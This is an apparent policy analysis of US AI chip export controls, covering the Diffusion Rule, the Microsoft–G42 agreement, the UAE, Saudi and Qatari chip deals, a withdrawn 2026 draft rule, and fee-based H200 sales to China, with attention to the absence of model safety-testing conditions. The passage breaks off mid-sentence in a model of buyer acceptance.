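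Enforcement after delivery relied on reports, audits and the threat of losing future chips. An applicant for national approval had to explain how it could verify that chips had stayed in the country, for instance by timing signals to nearby secure servers. BIS could revoke a company's approval in one country or worldwide, deny it further licences and seek penalties under US law. The 19 conditions gave Washington no right to demand chips back, whereas every new 123 agreement lets it demand the return of nuclear goods.

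### Safety testing and published models

None of the 19 conditions required a company to test a model for dangerous abilities. BIS had announced that those who accepted "certain safety and security mitigations" would get access, but the conditions dealt with theft, diversion and a short list of forbidden uses. Of the safety commitments an exporter might ask for, the rule covered two fairly well: inspections and security for model weights. It restricted where companies trained large models but not how large the models could be. Companies had to report lost chips and breaches of the conditions, but not accidents or misuse involving their models.

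BIS justified the rule partly by the risk that advanced models would help non-experts make chemical or biological weapons, one of the dangers that safety tests look for. The rule was meant to slow the spread of the largest clusters and most advanced model weights, to allow time to understand each generation of models and develop "safety mitigations". BIS did not specify who would develop these mitigations or require any buyer to adopt them.

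BIS could have added safety testing later for some buyers. The rule allowed extra requirements for national approvals, depending on the risks in the country concerned. It barred BIS from adding to the 19 conditions when first granting a company universal approval. An American company that trained the largest models would have applied for universal approval, so BIS would have had the least freedom to require safety tests from the companies whose models most needed them.

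The rule also required a separate licence for model weights, following the nuclear practice of controlling what supplied goods produce. If a developer abroad used controlled chips to train a model with 10<sup>26</sup> operations or more, the whole model came under US export law and remained under it even after further training on other chips. BIS would normally deny licences to send such weights to companies based outside the allied group.

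Models with published weights were exempt, and the 19 conditions did not restrict publication. A developer therefore needed a licence to send its weights to one customer in India, but not to publish them worldwide. BIS reasoned that open models helped small companies and independent safety researchers, and said it knew of none above the threshold. It also exempted any closed model weaker than the best published one, since there would be little reason to steal it. These exemptions make sense for a rule against theft, but they leave a large gap in a safety rule, because publishing a dangerous model does not make it safer.

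### The debate over the rule

The main argument for the rule was that diversion can happen in any country. BIS cited public reporting that Chinese companies had bought controlled chips through subsidiaries in countries that needed no license. A worldwide license requirement would show BIS where chips went and let it ask for security measures in return for access. The Carnegie Endowment adds that a standard procedure would replace slow negotiations like G42's and keep the most important data centers in the United States and its closest partners. Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei and Matt Pottinger, a deputy national security adviser in Trump's first term, supported the approach in the *Wall Street Journal*. The bipartisan House committee on competition with China also supported it.

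Nvidia and the cloud company Oracle lobbied hard against the rule, which Oracle called "the most destructive to ever hit the U.S. technology industry". Both companies stood to lose sales, but they also argued that countries facing caps and paperwork would turn to Huawei and other Chinese suppliers. Biden officials answered that China had too few advanced chips to export. Huawei did not appear to have built any data center abroad with its own advanced chips, and Chinese companies were still smuggling in Western ones. IFP's low estimates of Chinese chip output support the officials' claim. But the claim would hold only until China could supply its own market, and the rule gave China another reason to build the capacity to do so.

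*The AI Diffusion Framework* (Harithas, 2025), a report for the Washington think tank CSIS, warned that capped countries would have more reason to build on openly published models, many of them Chinese, and that the United States could lose influence over AI software even while it dominated chips. China's chip shortage is a weaker reply to this concern, because a country can run a Chinese model on the American chips its cap allows. The rule also exempted openly published models, which would have made them even more attractive.

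Allies objected to their status under the rule, which listed 19 of NATO's 32 members in the capped group, including Poland, Greece and Portugal. India was also in that group. The Carnegie Endowment expected the caps to have little practical effect on most countries, since few planned data centers big enough to reach them. In its report, CSIS considered this view too simple, because Malaysia had been on course to become the third-largest data-center country by 2026, and Singapore, Indonesia, India and Saudi Arabia also had much at stake.

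The nuclear comparison supports the allies' complaint. Under the 1992 rule, any non-nuclear-weapon state can meet the full-scope condition by opening its nuclear material to inspectors. Under the Diffusion Rule, Poland could agree to everything the US asked and still face a cap that did not apply to Germany.

### Suspension and repeal

Companies had until 15 May 2025 to start complying with most of the rule. Two days before the deadline, Jeffery Kessler, the Trump administration official in charge of BIS, announced plans to replace the rule. The Commerce Department complained of "burdensome new regulatory requirements", according to the Star Tribune's *Trump administration rescinds curbs on AI chip exports to foreign markets*. Swanson (2025) reports in *BIS Reverses Course On AI Diffusion Rule* that BIS also cited diplomatic tension with partners that the rule had given "second-tier" status.

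The announcement left the rule formally in place, but Kessler told enforcement staff to ignore it until BIS rescinded it. Older licence requirements for China and most of the Middle East also stayed in force, according to Mondaq's *BIS Rescinds Its AI Diffusion Rule And Issues Compliance Guidance*, which describes Kessler's instruction too. The US government resumed negotiating with individual governments, including the Emirates and Saudi Arabia. CustomsMobile, a website that copies the federal code, still showed the 19 conditions in August 2026. BIS formally rescinded the rule in its November 2026 regulation on remote access to chips, which states that the Diffusion Rule "has never been enforced", according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026).

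It is therefore unknown how many companies would have accepted the rule's conditions, or how many governments would have given assurances to double their caps. The G42 deal is the nearest evidence, but G42 was an unusually eager buyer.

### How close it came to a full-scope condition

Several conditions covered more than the chips an exporter supplied. BIS calculated the geographic shares from all the powerful chips that a company, its parents and its subsidiaries owned, regardless of who made them. The twice-yearly count also included parents and subsidiaries. The limit on training applied to the whole corporate group, so a company could not avoid it by using chips it already had.

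The ban on depending on Chinese chips also limited substitution, because an approved company had to show that it no longer relied on Huawei chips, which it could otherwise have used for work it wanted to hide. Full-scope nuclear safeguards allow a state to keep reactors from other suppliers if it opens them to inspectors. The Diffusion Rule instead required approved companies to stop relying on the other suppliers, so BIS did not have to inspect those suppliers' chips, but buyers had a strong commercial reason to object.

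But these conditions covered companies, not states. If one company in a capped country had approval and its competitor ran only Chinese chips, the competitor would owe BIS no reports and could train whatever it liked, while the approved company would keep its allowance. Government assurances would not have closed this gap, since they concerned the protection of American chips and not the country's other computing. The twice-yearly count also left out facilities in barred countries.

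The gap might have been smaller in states where the government owns most of the industry. If one sovereign wealth fund controlled both the approved company and its competitor, the wording on parents and subsidiaries could have required the approved company to report the competitor's chips. BIS never had to decide how far up a chain of state ownership the term "parent" applied.

The conditions on diversion also had the widest scope. The ban on censorship and unlawful surveillance, the clearest conduct condition among the 19, applied only to the use of goods under US export control. A company could have used older equipment from outside US jurisdiction for surveillance without breaking that condition, but it would still have had to report the chips in its sister companies' data centers.

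## Chip deals with the United Arab Emirates and Saudi Arabia

In April 2024 Microsoft announced that it would pay $1.5 billion for a minority stake in G42, the Emirati AI company that gave up Huawei equipment to get American chips. The two companies also agreed to terms on responsible AI as well as security, the closest existing example of a conduct condition. Later deals with the Emirates and Saudi Arabia involved many more chips, but their published terms cover only security and money.

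### Microsoft's agreement with G42

The Intergovernmental Assurance Agreement is between two companies, Microsoft and G42, which wrote it in consultation with the American and Emirati governments. Each company gives security assurances to its own government, and in May 2024 the two governments had no direct agreement on transfers of the technology, according to Free Malaysia Today's *Microsoft’s UAE deal could transfer key US chips, AI tech abroad* (2024), a Reuters report based on interviews with Microsoft executives. A promise from G42 may come close to one from the state, because the Emirates' national security adviser oversees the company, according to Associated Press' *Microsoft invests $1.5 billion in Emirati AI company G42* (2024).

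When Reuters reported on the agreement's safeguards, the companies had not published them. Michael McCaul, the Republican chairman of the House foreign affairs committee, complained that Congress had not received a comprehensive briefing. Outsiders know only what the companies and the Emirati government have disclosed about the agreement.

Under the disclosed security terms, G42 must find out who is using Microsoft's technology, must not let Chinese companies train AI models with it, and must follow US regulations as they change. G42 also has a policy of not doing business with anyone on the US government's main list of restricted parties.

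The terms on AI development are vaguer. Microsoft (2024) promised "secure, trusted, and responsible development and deployment of AI". Five months later, *Another important step in advancing responsible AI to serve the world* (Microsoft, 2024) reported that G42 was adopting Microsoft's responsible AI policies, partly because of commitments to the two governments. These policies govern how a company designs and uses AI applications. They include safety and cybersecurity plans for training and deploying models, and "red teaming", in which testers attack a system to find its weaknesses.

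That is a weak conduct condition. Microsoft wrote the policies and can presumably rewrite them. The public descriptions mention no test for dangerous abilities, such as helping someone make a biological weapon, and no result that would require G42 to hold back a model. Microsoft presents red teaming as a way to harden systems against attack, which is a narrower purpose than finding dangerous abilities.

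It is also unclear whether the policies cover everything G42 does. Microsoft's announcement refers to technologies running on Azure, its cloud platform, and G42 was moving its older cloud systems there. But G42 had also worked with the American chip company Cerebras to build Jais, an Arabic language model. If the policies apply only to work on Azure, G42 could train a model elsewhere without following them.

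Microsoft does most of the checking on G42. The companies' joint compliance committee meets every quarter, their teams review progress weekly, and Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, sits on G42's board. Microsoft mentions "support and oversight" by both governments but does not explain what officials examine. Microsoft knows far more about AI systems than most government inspectors would, but it is also G42's shareholder and business partner, and it would lose money if G42 lost its chips because of a serious finding.

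If G42 breaks the agreement, Microsoft can impose financial penalties and enforce them through arbitration in London. According to Microsoft, it could seize G42's assets in many countries without going through the Emirati courts. Seizing assets is more practical than demanding goods back under a nuclear agreement, because it does not need the buyer's cooperation. However, this remedy belongs to Microsoft, not the US government, and no public information shows whether skipping a safety test would count as a breach.

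Washington had leverage because it had power over the next stage of the deal. Smith expected that stage to include exports of model weights, and Microsoft executives acknowledged that the deal needed the Commerce Department's approval. Smith described the provisions for that approval as "informal". He admitted that nobody could yet encrypt weights while a model was running, so Microsoft was considering a "vault within a vault", a separate, restricted area of the data center.

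In February 2025, G42, Microsoft and an Abu Dhabi university launched a Responsible AI Foundation, according to *Abu Dhabi’s G42 and Microsoft launch Responsible AI Foundation* (Rose, 2025). It promotes responsible AI governance in the Middle East and the Global South, which is different from inspecting G42.

### The Emirati deal of May 2025

On 15 May 2025, during President Trump's visit to Abu Dhabi, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick and Khaldoon Al Mubarak, head of the Emirati state investor Mubadala, signed an agreement to build a five-gigawatt AI campus, according to the U.S.-U.A.E. Business Council's *U.S.-U.A.E. AI Collaboration Leaps Forward*. Lennart Heim of the RAND Corporation, quoted by The National (2025), estimated that a campus of that size could support 2.5 million Nvidia B200 chips.

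According to press reports of the accord, the Emirates may buy up to 500,000 chips a year, a rate that would take five years to fill the campus. TechInformed reports that the arrangement runs at least through 2027 and could continue to 2030. G42 would get a fifth of the chips, and American cloud companies would own and operate most of the rest. Before Trump's trip, the American plan had at one point been about 100,000 chips a year in total, according to The Star's *US clears Nvidia sales to UAE amid AI diplomacy* (2025), which carries Bloomberg's reporting.

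In return, the Emirates promised to invest $1.4 trillion in the United States over a decade. Tom's Hardware's *U.S. finally grants Nvidia license to ship AI GPUs to UAE* reports that the two sides are to match each other's contributions dollar for dollar.

The first licences, in October 2025, covered several billion dollars' worth of Nvidia chips for Oracle and other American customers with projects in the Emirates, according to Bloomberg's *Trump Team Approves Nvidia Chip Sales for US Projects in UAE* (2025). G42 got none, but in November the Commerce Department authorised it to buy the equivalent of up to 35,000 GB300s, about a third of its reported share for one year. The U.S. Department of Commerce's *Statement on UAE and Saudi Chip Exports* makes the approval conditional on "rigorous security and reporting requirements", which BIS would monitor, but does not list them.

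By the measure BIS uses, this partial approval amounts to 1.8 to 2.7 times the Diffusion Rule's ordinary three-year cap for a whole country, depending on whether one uses the chip's eight-bit or four-bit speed. At peak eight-bit speed, 35,000 GB300s could perform 10<sup>26</sup> operations in less than a week. No published term limits the size of the models G42 may train on them.

The Emirati ambassador confirmed in May 2026 that the first batch of advanced chips had arrived, according to the UAE Embassy's *The UAE-US AI & Advanced Tech Partnership*, which does not give the number of chips. The embassy expected the campus's first 500 megawatts to start operating in 2026.

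The most detailed public account of monitoring also comes from the embassy, which says G42 is testing a system called the Common Operating Picture. The system uses cryptography to track the work done on G42's chips and would show American officials in real time whether unauthorised users have access. If it works as claimed, it would give the United States much more information than the twice-yearly chip counts in the Diffusion Rule.

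But Jacob Helberg, the US State Department's under secretary for economic affairs, has called the system "a voluntary framework". That means it is not a condition of supply, because G42 could stop using it without breaching a licence. The system's stated purpose is to catch forbidden users. Its records might also show that an authorised user was training a very large model, but nobody has announced that the system will check for this.

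### Licence-free chips and the "U.S. companies" clause

In July 2026 BIS stopped requiring individual licences for the largest Emirati buyers. The Federal Register rule *Enhanced Favorable Treatment for the United Arab Emirates Under the Export Administration* (2026) lets Emirati government agencies, G42, its cloud subsidiary Core42 and eight American companies receive advanced chips in the Emirates without a licence. The American companies are Amazon, Apple, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, Oracle and xAI. Other buyers in the Emirates still need a licence, and all buyers remain subject to end-use controls.

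The rule sets no standards for data-center security or model testing at G42. If the November 2025 requirements still apply, they do so through undisclosed arrangements. BIS justified the change by citing the Emirates' export controls, investment in the United States and support against Iran, including during the 2026 American military operation. It also noted that it keeps an export control officer in the country. The approved recipients include the Emirati armed forces, whereas the nuclear agreement with the Emirates forbids any military use of American goods.

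G42 and Core42 lose their approval on 6 April 2027 unless BIS decides otherwise. In the rule's introduction, BIS says the two companies must apply again if they "fail to become U.S. companies" by that date, but the regulation itself contains only the expiry date.

Neither text defines a US company. EnterpriseAM's *Will G42 become a US company?* (2026) asked whether it would be enough for G42 to incorporate in an American state, or whether it would have to sell a majority stake to an American owner. Export control experts told the publication they had never seen such a clause. They offered three explanations:

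- Washington wanted an exit in case problems arose, such as AI technology reaching China.
- It wanted something to trade in wider economic talks.
- It wanted a stake in the company, as it had taken in Intel.

G42 pitches its computers to other governments as a way to run AI without coming under American law. That pitch would be much harder to make if G42 were an American company, because US courts can order American companies to hand over data held abroad. June Park, a political economist quoted in EnterpriseAM's *A chip deadline and a war will test how much of its* (2026), expects Abu Dhabi to try to keep the approval without restructuring the company.

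If G42 were an American company, any future US law on AI developers would apply to it far more easily than to a foreign customer. The US government could then regulate G42's models without putting safety terms in a chip licence, but BIS has not given this as a reason for the clause.

### Saudi Arabia

The Saudi deals of May 2025 were mostly company projects within a $600 billion economic package. According to the research firm SemiAnalysis, the Saudi developer DataVolt would invest $20 billion in American data centers, while Oracle committed $14 billion over ten years to projects in the kingdom. Humain, a new state-backed AI company, planned to install up to 500 megawatts of AMD systems and 500 megawatts of Nvidia systems over five years, starting with 18,000 Nvidia GB300 chips. Humain's memorandum with the chip designer Qualcomm was not binding.

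The American and Saudi governments signed an AI partnership in November 2025. That month Humain received a licence for the equivalent of up to 35,000 GB300s, the same as G42's. On the day of the approval, Humain announced plans to buy 600,000 Nvidia chips, Business Recorder reports, so the licence covered about 6 percent of the plan. Humain and xAI also planned to jointly develop data centers in Saudi Arabia, including one of 500 megawatts.

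The Saudi security terms are as obscure as the Emirati ones. Alper and Nellis reported for Reuters in March 2026 that the Trump administration required the Saudi government to provide assurances before the kingdom could buy advanced chips, but they do not say what the government promised. These assurances were at least between governments, unlike the original agreement between Microsoft and G42.

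Some of the Saudi capacity now exists. The National's *Saudi Arabia expands AI capacity with AMD and Cisco* (2026) reports that AMD systems were running there by the end of August 2026, and TelecomTV's *Tareq Amin’s Humain flexes its AI muscle* reports that Humain's Nvidia-based cloud service already had government and business customers. In October, Humain announced another 84 megawatts with Nvidia, 50 of them for an unnamed American customer, according to The National's *Saudi Arabia's Humain expands Nvidia deal with 84MW AI computing plan* (2026).

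The table separates agreements and licences from plans.

| | United Arab Emirates | Saudi Arabia |
|---|---|---|
| Agreed between governments | AI partnership and five-gigawatt campus, May 2025 | AI partnership, November 2025 |
| Reported or planned purchases | Up to 500,000 chips a year, a fifth of them for G42 | 600,000 Nvidia chips for Humain |
| Approved for the local company | 35,000 GB300s for G42 in 2025; licence-free purchases from July 2026 | 35,000 GB300s for Humain in 2025 |
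| Delivered or operating | First batch delivered by May 2026, number unpublished | AMD and Nvidia systems operating by September 2026, number unpublished |
| Promised investment in the United States | $1.4 trillion over ten years | Part of the $600 billion package, including $20 billion from DataVolt |

Qatar reached a similar deal in November 2026. In *Commerce Department Announces SI Partnership Deal with Qatar* (2026), the U.S. Department of Commerce promises up to 300,000 advanced chips through 2028, a third for Qatar's national AI company and the rest for American companies' data centers there. The department compares the deal's security requirements to those in its earlier Gulf deals. The three subjects it names for these requirements, physical access, remote access and knowledge of customers, all concern diversion.

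### The draft rule of March 2026

In early March 2026 Reuters and Bloomberg revealed that the Trump administration was considering a general rule for chip exports. Alper and Nellis describe a draft that would have made the conditions stricter as orders grew:

| Size of order or installation | Proposed condition |
|---|---|
| Fewer than 1,000 chips | The exporter monitors the chips, and the buyer installs software that prevents it from linking them into a larger cluster |
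| Up to 100,000 | The buyer's government gives assurances |
| Up to 200,000 | US export control officials may also visit |
| 200,000 or more | The buyer's country invests in American AI data centers or gives security guarantees |

A buyer that met the conditions for the smallest orders could have bought chips without a licence. Fudan University's *The Trump Administration's New AI Export Review Shift* (2026), a critical Chinese analysis, reports that BIS would have counted these orders in GB300s or chips of equivalent power. The software requirement would have limited what small buyers could train as well as where the chips could go, even if officials intended it to stop smugglers from assembling large clusters out of small orders. Developers have to link many chips to train a large model, so a buyer with isolated chips could have used them for smaller tasks but not for a run of 10<sup>26</sup>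 operations.

Larger buyers faced no comparable limit, although they could train the most powerful models. The draft did not cover model weights either, according to Alper and Nellis. The apparent reasoning was that a large buyer's government could give enough assurance through promises, inspections or investment.

The site visits might have produced useful evidence. The Fudan analysis expected officials to inspect servers and read operating logs to check that nobody was using the servers for military work or renting them to Chinese companies. It objected that data centers in Europe and Southeast Asia would become something like American enclaves, and that customers might leave a provider that shared their information with Washington. A safety inspector examining unreleased models would need even more sensitive information and would probably meet stronger objections.

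Unlike the Diffusion Rule, the draft did not exempt close allies. The Fudan analysis gives the example of Nscale, a British company planning to supply Microsoft with computing from 200,000 GB300s. If BIS had treated those chips as one installation, the condition for the largest orders could have applied to Britain.

The Commerce Department confirmed that it was discussing a rule but denied that it would resemble the Diffusion Rule. The department wanted to formalise the approach of its Gulf agreements, in which both buyers had agreed to invest in the United States. A White House official told Axios that the draft did not reflect Trump's position on export controls, and another called it "a very, very early set of ideas". On 13 March the government's regulatory review office recorded that the proposal had been withdrawn, without giving reasons.

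### The American AI Exports Program

Three days after the withdrawal, the International Trade Administration, the part of the Commerce Department that promotes exports, opened a new phase of the American AI Exports Program. The program implements an executive order Trump signed in July 2025. Groups of American companies could propose packages of AI technology for foreign buyers during a 90-day period starting 1 April 2026.

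A package can include chips, data storage, AI models, cybersecurity and applications. According to the Fudan analysis, some groups would cover all of these and keep a standard offer ready for any buyer, while others would form for a particular deal and supply only what that deal required. The Commerce Secretary selects the groups in consultation with other departments, including State and Energy.

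The program selects sellers, whereas the draft rule set conditions for buyers. The Fudan analysis argues that Washington could influence data centers worldwide through a small number of chosen suppliers without reviewing every project. This could have one safety advantage, since a buyer that takes an American model as part of the package gets whatever testing and protections its developer has already built in, even if the buyer's government promises nothing.

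The package would not stop the buyer from running an untested model on the chips. Cybersecurity is the only safeguard among the listed components, and there is no sign that the department asks how the buyer will develop its own models. Washington would need a separate condition to prevent the use of untested models.

### Whether bargaining produces firmer commitments

Supporters of the Gulf deals consider them a model for other countries. Soliman (2026), in *US Authorizes Chips for the UAE, Saudi Arabia*, describes a framework that governments in East Africa and South Asia could also use to connect to American technology on American security terms. He argues that clear standards would encourage them to choose it over Chinese alternatives.

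The strongest evidence for this view is that G42 gave up Huawei equipment and Chinese investments, accepted a compliance committee with Microsoft and began testing a monitoring system that no general rule required. A negotiator can ask for measures that fit one buyer and use that buyer's desire for chips to get them, while a general rule also has to be acceptable for countries such as Poland and Brazil.

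Investment might also help with enforcement, because a country with hundreds of billions of dollars in American projects has more to lose from a dispute with the United States. Similarly, Microsoft could seize G42's foreign assets after a breach.

Critics doubt that the United States got enough security in return for the number of chips it approved. According to Bloomberg's reporting in The Star, some American officials felt that the May 2025 accord lacked detailed security conditions and that the United States received too little, especially on China, for the increase to 500,000 chips a year. Saif Khan, a former Biden official at the Institute for Progress, thought the March 2026 draft could help against smuggling and make the largest clusters more secure. But he worried that because it covered the whole world, officials would use it as "negotiation leverage with allies rather than for security".

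Reuters reported that, under the draft, a country could have qualified for the largest orders by investing in American data centers or by giving security guarantees. If so, a rich buyer could have invested instead of accepting stricter security. The Fudan analysis reports that such a buyer would have needed to do both. The administration withdrew the draft without publishing it, so it is unclear which account is right.

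Secrecy weakens the claim that bargaining yields firmer commitments. The Diffusion Rule's 19 conditions were public, so anyone could see what an approved company had promised. Nobody outside the Gulf negotiations can tell whether Humain accepted stricter terms than G42, or what either must do to keep its chips. In the 1970s Japan judged how serious the United States was about safeguards by what the Americans asked of Egypt and Israel. A government now bargaining for chips can see the Emirates' $1.4 trillion pledge but not their security commitments, and could reasonably conclude that money matters more than security.

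US policy has also been less predictable than a buyer would want before making demanding promises. In November 2026 Trump threatened to tax American companies that build data centers overseas (The National, *Trump's threat on AI data centres could be an opportunity for the*, 2026). Three days later his administration announced the Qatar deal, which reserves 200,000 chips for American companies' data centers there. BIS also tightened its rules on foreign data centers that month (Johnson, *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad*, 2026).

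Bargaining seems to have produced firmer commitments from G42 before it had its chips than afterwards. G42 made its biggest concessions while waiting for approval. Since then it has become easier for G42 to get chips, and the one deadline it faces concerns its nationality rather than its security or its models.

Cutting off that access would now also cost Americans money. Microsoft and the American investment firm Silver Lake own stakes in G42, and MGX, Abu Dhabi's AI investment fund, has invested in OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI. EnterpriseAM counts these investments as Emirati leverage in the talks over April 2027. The investment Washington asked for in return for chips gives the United States a reason to keep supplying them.

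## Nvidia chip sales to China in exchange for payment

In August 2025 Nvidia and its competitor AMD agreed to give the US government 15 percent of their revenue from certain chips sold in China, in return for export licences. Four months later President Trump offered China a much more powerful Nvidia chip, the H200, on condition of a 25 percent payment, but the Chinese government refused most of the H200s. The sellers paid in the China deals, whereas in the Gulf deals the buyers' countries had promised to invest in the United States.

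### The 15 percent share

Nvidia designed the H20 and AMD the MI308 for the Chinese market, to comply with earlier US controls. In April 2025 the Trump administration halted sales of both chips on national security grounds, and in July it agreed to let them resume. Lowenkron and Sasso (2025) reported the payment terms on 10 August, and Trump confirmed them the next day. According to Fortune (2025), he had first asked for 20 percent and credited Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, with bargaining him down.

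The government never put the 15 percent share into a regulation. Nvidia's quarterly report of May 2026 describes it as an "expectation" that officials expressed. Nvidia reported about $60 million in revenue from the licensed H20 sales, so a 15 percent share would be only about $9 million.

Fortune reported that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent presented the arrangement as a model for other companies that wanted to sell sensitive technology to China. In another Fortune article, Jennifer Lind, an international relations scholar at Dartmouth College, called it "ruinous for a functioning export control regime". She argued that the government seemed to decide which exports to allow based on politics rather than their effect on Chinese military power.

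A payment does not itself reduce the risk that justified the control. The government had a security reason to require a licence only if H20s would help the Chinese military, and they would help it just as much after Nvidia had paid. A charge could reduce sales by raising the price, but there is no sign that the later 25 percent charge did so. Nvidia (2026) reported in August that it had been unable to pass any of the charge on to its Chinese customers. The buyers therefore gave up nothing, while the US government gained a financial interest in further sales.

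### The terms for the H200

On 8 December 2025 Trump announced that the United States would allow sales of Nvidia's H200 and AMD's comparable MI325X to China for a 25 percent fee, according to a law-firm note on JD Supra. *Alibaba and ByteDance move to secure Nvidia's H200 chips* (2025), a Reuters report in Business Day, estimates that the H200 is almost six times as powerful as the H20.

The BIS rule that carried out the offer took effect on 15 January 2026 and does not mention a fee. The government instead collects the money as a 25 percent tariff when the chips enter the United States. TSMC makes the H200 in Taiwan, but BIS offers case-by-case review only for chips shipped to China from the United States after an American laboratory has tested them there. Direct shipments from other countries still face a presumption of denial, so Nvidia has to import the chips first and pay the tariff.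 Morgan Lewis' *BIS Revises Export Review Policy for Advanced AI Chips Destined for China* (2026) notes that the government raised the tariff in parallel, using the same performance thresholds as the rule.

| Term | What it requires | Main purpose |
|---|---|---|
| Performance limits | TPP below 21,000 and memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes a second | Keep the newest chips out of China |
| Sales cap | Computing power sent to China no more than 50 percent of what US customers have received in the same chip | Keep the United States ahead in quantity |
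| US supply | No delay to American orders, and no loss of factory capacity that serves them | Put American customers first |
| Testing | A check by an independent US laboratory before export | Confirm that the chips match the application |
| Forbidden uses | No military, intelligence, nuclear, missile, chemical or biological weapons use, and no blacklisted parties | Prevent diversion |
| Remote users | Customer screening, and a list of cloud users from China and seven other countries | Prevent diversion |
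| Trained models | Limits on who may receive models that cloud customers train on the chips | Prevent diversion of what the chips produce |
| Physical security | A description of the buyer's protections | Prevent theft |
| Tariff, outside the rule | 25 percent on import into the United States | Raise revenue |

The H200 computes as fast as the H100, so its TPP of 15,832 is about three-quarters of the limit. The sales cap is cumulative, so if Nvidia had shipped a million of a given chip to American customers since its launch, it could send 500,000 to China. An old chip with years of American sales has a large allowance, which stops growing once American customers move on to newer models.

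The laboratory must have its headquarters in the United States and no financial stake in the sale, and it chooses the sample it tests. The Bureau of Industry and Security said in its press release that testing would verify "performance and security", but the specifications listed in its rule cover only speed, memory and connections between chips.

Most of the promises concern the Chinese buyer, but the American exporter has to certify them. BIS can check the certifications by any method it considers appropriate. The rule does not require inspections in China or regular reports after delivery, whereas the Diffusion Rule required audits and twice-yearly chip counts. BIS may have added terms to the individual licences, which it does not publish.

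### Whether any term covers how the buyer develops AI

None of the terms requires a buyer to test a model, limit a training run or report an accident. A buyer could train any model on its H200s as long as only permitted users used them.

The term on trained models comes closest to a condition on conduct. If a Chinese buyer rents out its H200s, the exporter must verify that nobody will transfer the weights of models trained on them to users not disclosed in the licence application, or without permission from BIS. The buyer must also prevent military and blacklisted users from accessing those models remotely.

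Read literally, this restriction could prevent a cloud company such as Alibaba from publishing the weights of a model it had trained on H200s, because anyone could then download them. Alibaba has published many of its Qwen models. The rule does not address publication, and it is unclear whether someone who downloads a model counts as an "end user". The restriction applies only to buyers that offer cloud services, so a developer that used its chips only for its own work could publish its models freely, even if they were just as dangerous.

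The administration defended the sales on commercial and strategic grounds. Trump argued that they would reduce demand for chips from the Chinese designers Huawei and Cambricon, according to Asia Financial's *US Begins Reviewing Licences For Sale of H200 Chips to China*. Chris McGuire, a former Biden official quoted in the same article, objected that advanced chips were "the one thing holding China back in AI". Both arguments are about how much computing power China should have and who should supply it, not how Chinese developers should use it.

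### Legal doubts about the payment

The US Constitution forbids any "Tax or Duty" on goods exported from a state. The government may charge exporters for services, but in *United States v. United States Shoe Corp.* (1998) the Supreme Court struck down a harbor charge on exports because it was based on the cargo's value rather than the services used. A 15 percent share of revenue also depends on value. The Export Control Reform Act separately forbids fees in connection with licence applications.

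For the H20, the government could reply that the companies agreed to pay, and that a chip shipped from Taiwan to China is not an export from any American state. Neither reply is clearly enough, because a company that needs a licence has little choice but to agree, and the ban on licence fees makes no exception for chips made abroad.

The H200 payment has a firmer legal basis because the government collects it as a tariff on imports under Section 232 of the Trade Expansion Act of 1962, which lets the president restrict imports that threaten national security. But Nvidia brings these chips into the country only for testing on the way to China. A challenger could argue that the tariff is in practice an export tax, and that chips that leave again do not threaten the United States.

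Nvidia warned investors in August 2025 that a request for a share of its revenue could lead to litigation and help competitors outside the arrangement. The companies that pay would be the most natural plaintiffs, but they wanted the licences. These doubts concern payment, so they would not apply to a condition that a buyer test its models or admit inspectors. That condition would instead raise the question of how far BIS's authority extends.

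### China's response

The Chinese government was already discouraging purchases from Nvidia before Trump's December offer. After American lawmakers proposed requiring security features in exported chips, it publicly questioned whether the H20 had built-in vulnerabilities. According to Business Day, it then barred state-funded data centers and Chinese technology companies from buying Nvidia's AI chips.

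Chinese regulators had set their own conditions when they approved Nvidia's purchase of Mellanox, a networking company, including fair treatment of Chinese customers. In September 2025 they announced a preliminary finding that Nvidia had broken those conditions by offering China weaker chips, as US export controls required.

The Chinese companies ByteDance and Alibaba asked Nvidia about large H200 orders within days of Trump's announcement. Chinese officials held emergency meetings and considered making companies buy a set ratio of Chinese chips with each H200, according to Business Standard's *Nvidia aims to begin H200 chip shipments to China by mid-February* (2025). Nvidia told customers that it hoped to deliver 40,000 to 80,000 chips by mid-February 2026.

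BIS granted the first licences that month and had cleared more than ten Chinese companies by May, but Beijing had not approved the imports, MLex's *Nvidia excludes China data center revenue from outlook amid H200 delay* (2026) reports. In July Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, told Congress that only a "very small quantity" had arrived, according to Quaggin (2026), in *US says Nvidia's H200 exports to China remain 'trivial' despite approvals*. Nvidia's sales to China of data-center chips from the Hopper family, which includes the H20 and the H200, show how slowly the trade developed:

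| Quarter ending | Hopper data-center sales to China |
|---|---|
| 27 April 2025 | $4.6 billion |
| 26 April 2026 | None |
| 26 July 2026 | Less than 1 percent of data-center revenue, or under $0.9 billion |
| 25 October 2026 | $2.4 billion |

The autumn increase came after Beijing partly opened the market to Nvidia chips. The Information reported in July that Beijing would let companies buy limited quantities for training models, possibly fewer than 200,000 chips in total, but wanted them to prefer Chinese chips for inference (running finished models). A November Reuters report carried by CNA, *Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval*, found that several large internet companies had each received about 10,000 H200s.

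Two anonymous sources cited in the same report said about 600,000 H200s were waiting in Hong Kong. That is hard to reconcile with Nvidia's accounts, because even at $20,000 each, 600,000 chips would have brought in $12 billion, five times what Nvidia reported for the quarter. Nvidia may not have recorded most of them as sold, or the estimate may be too high.

On 17 November Nvidia announced that it had stopped shipping licensed Hopper chips to China. Its interim chief executive, Colette Kress, gave no reason, according to The Straits Times' *Nvidia stops selling AI chips to China despite US approval*. Beijing's import limits are only one possible explanation, because Huang, who had lobbied for the sales, had left the company the week before, and BIS had just tightened its rules on foreign data centers. But The Vanguard USA's *Nvidia Stops Shipping Licensed H200 Chips to China* (2026) reports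 that Jacob Feldgoise, a researcher at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, said China had largely refused deliveries even before Nvidia stopped.

### When a buyer would rather go without

Chinese companies wanted H200s, but their government wanted to reduce China's dependence on American technology. By the end of October, sellers on the unofficial market were asking more than 6 million yuan, about $900,000, for a server with eight H200s, roughly three times the price a year earlier. Companies willing to pay that much would probably have accepted stricter terms than those in the January rule, but Beijing decided how many chips could enter the country.

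A simple model shows how this limits an exporter. Let *V* be the value of the chips to whoever decides on the purchase, and *D* the cost, in that decision-maker's view, of depending on a foreign supplier. The most burdensome set of conditions that the decision-maker would accept costs

*V* − *D*.

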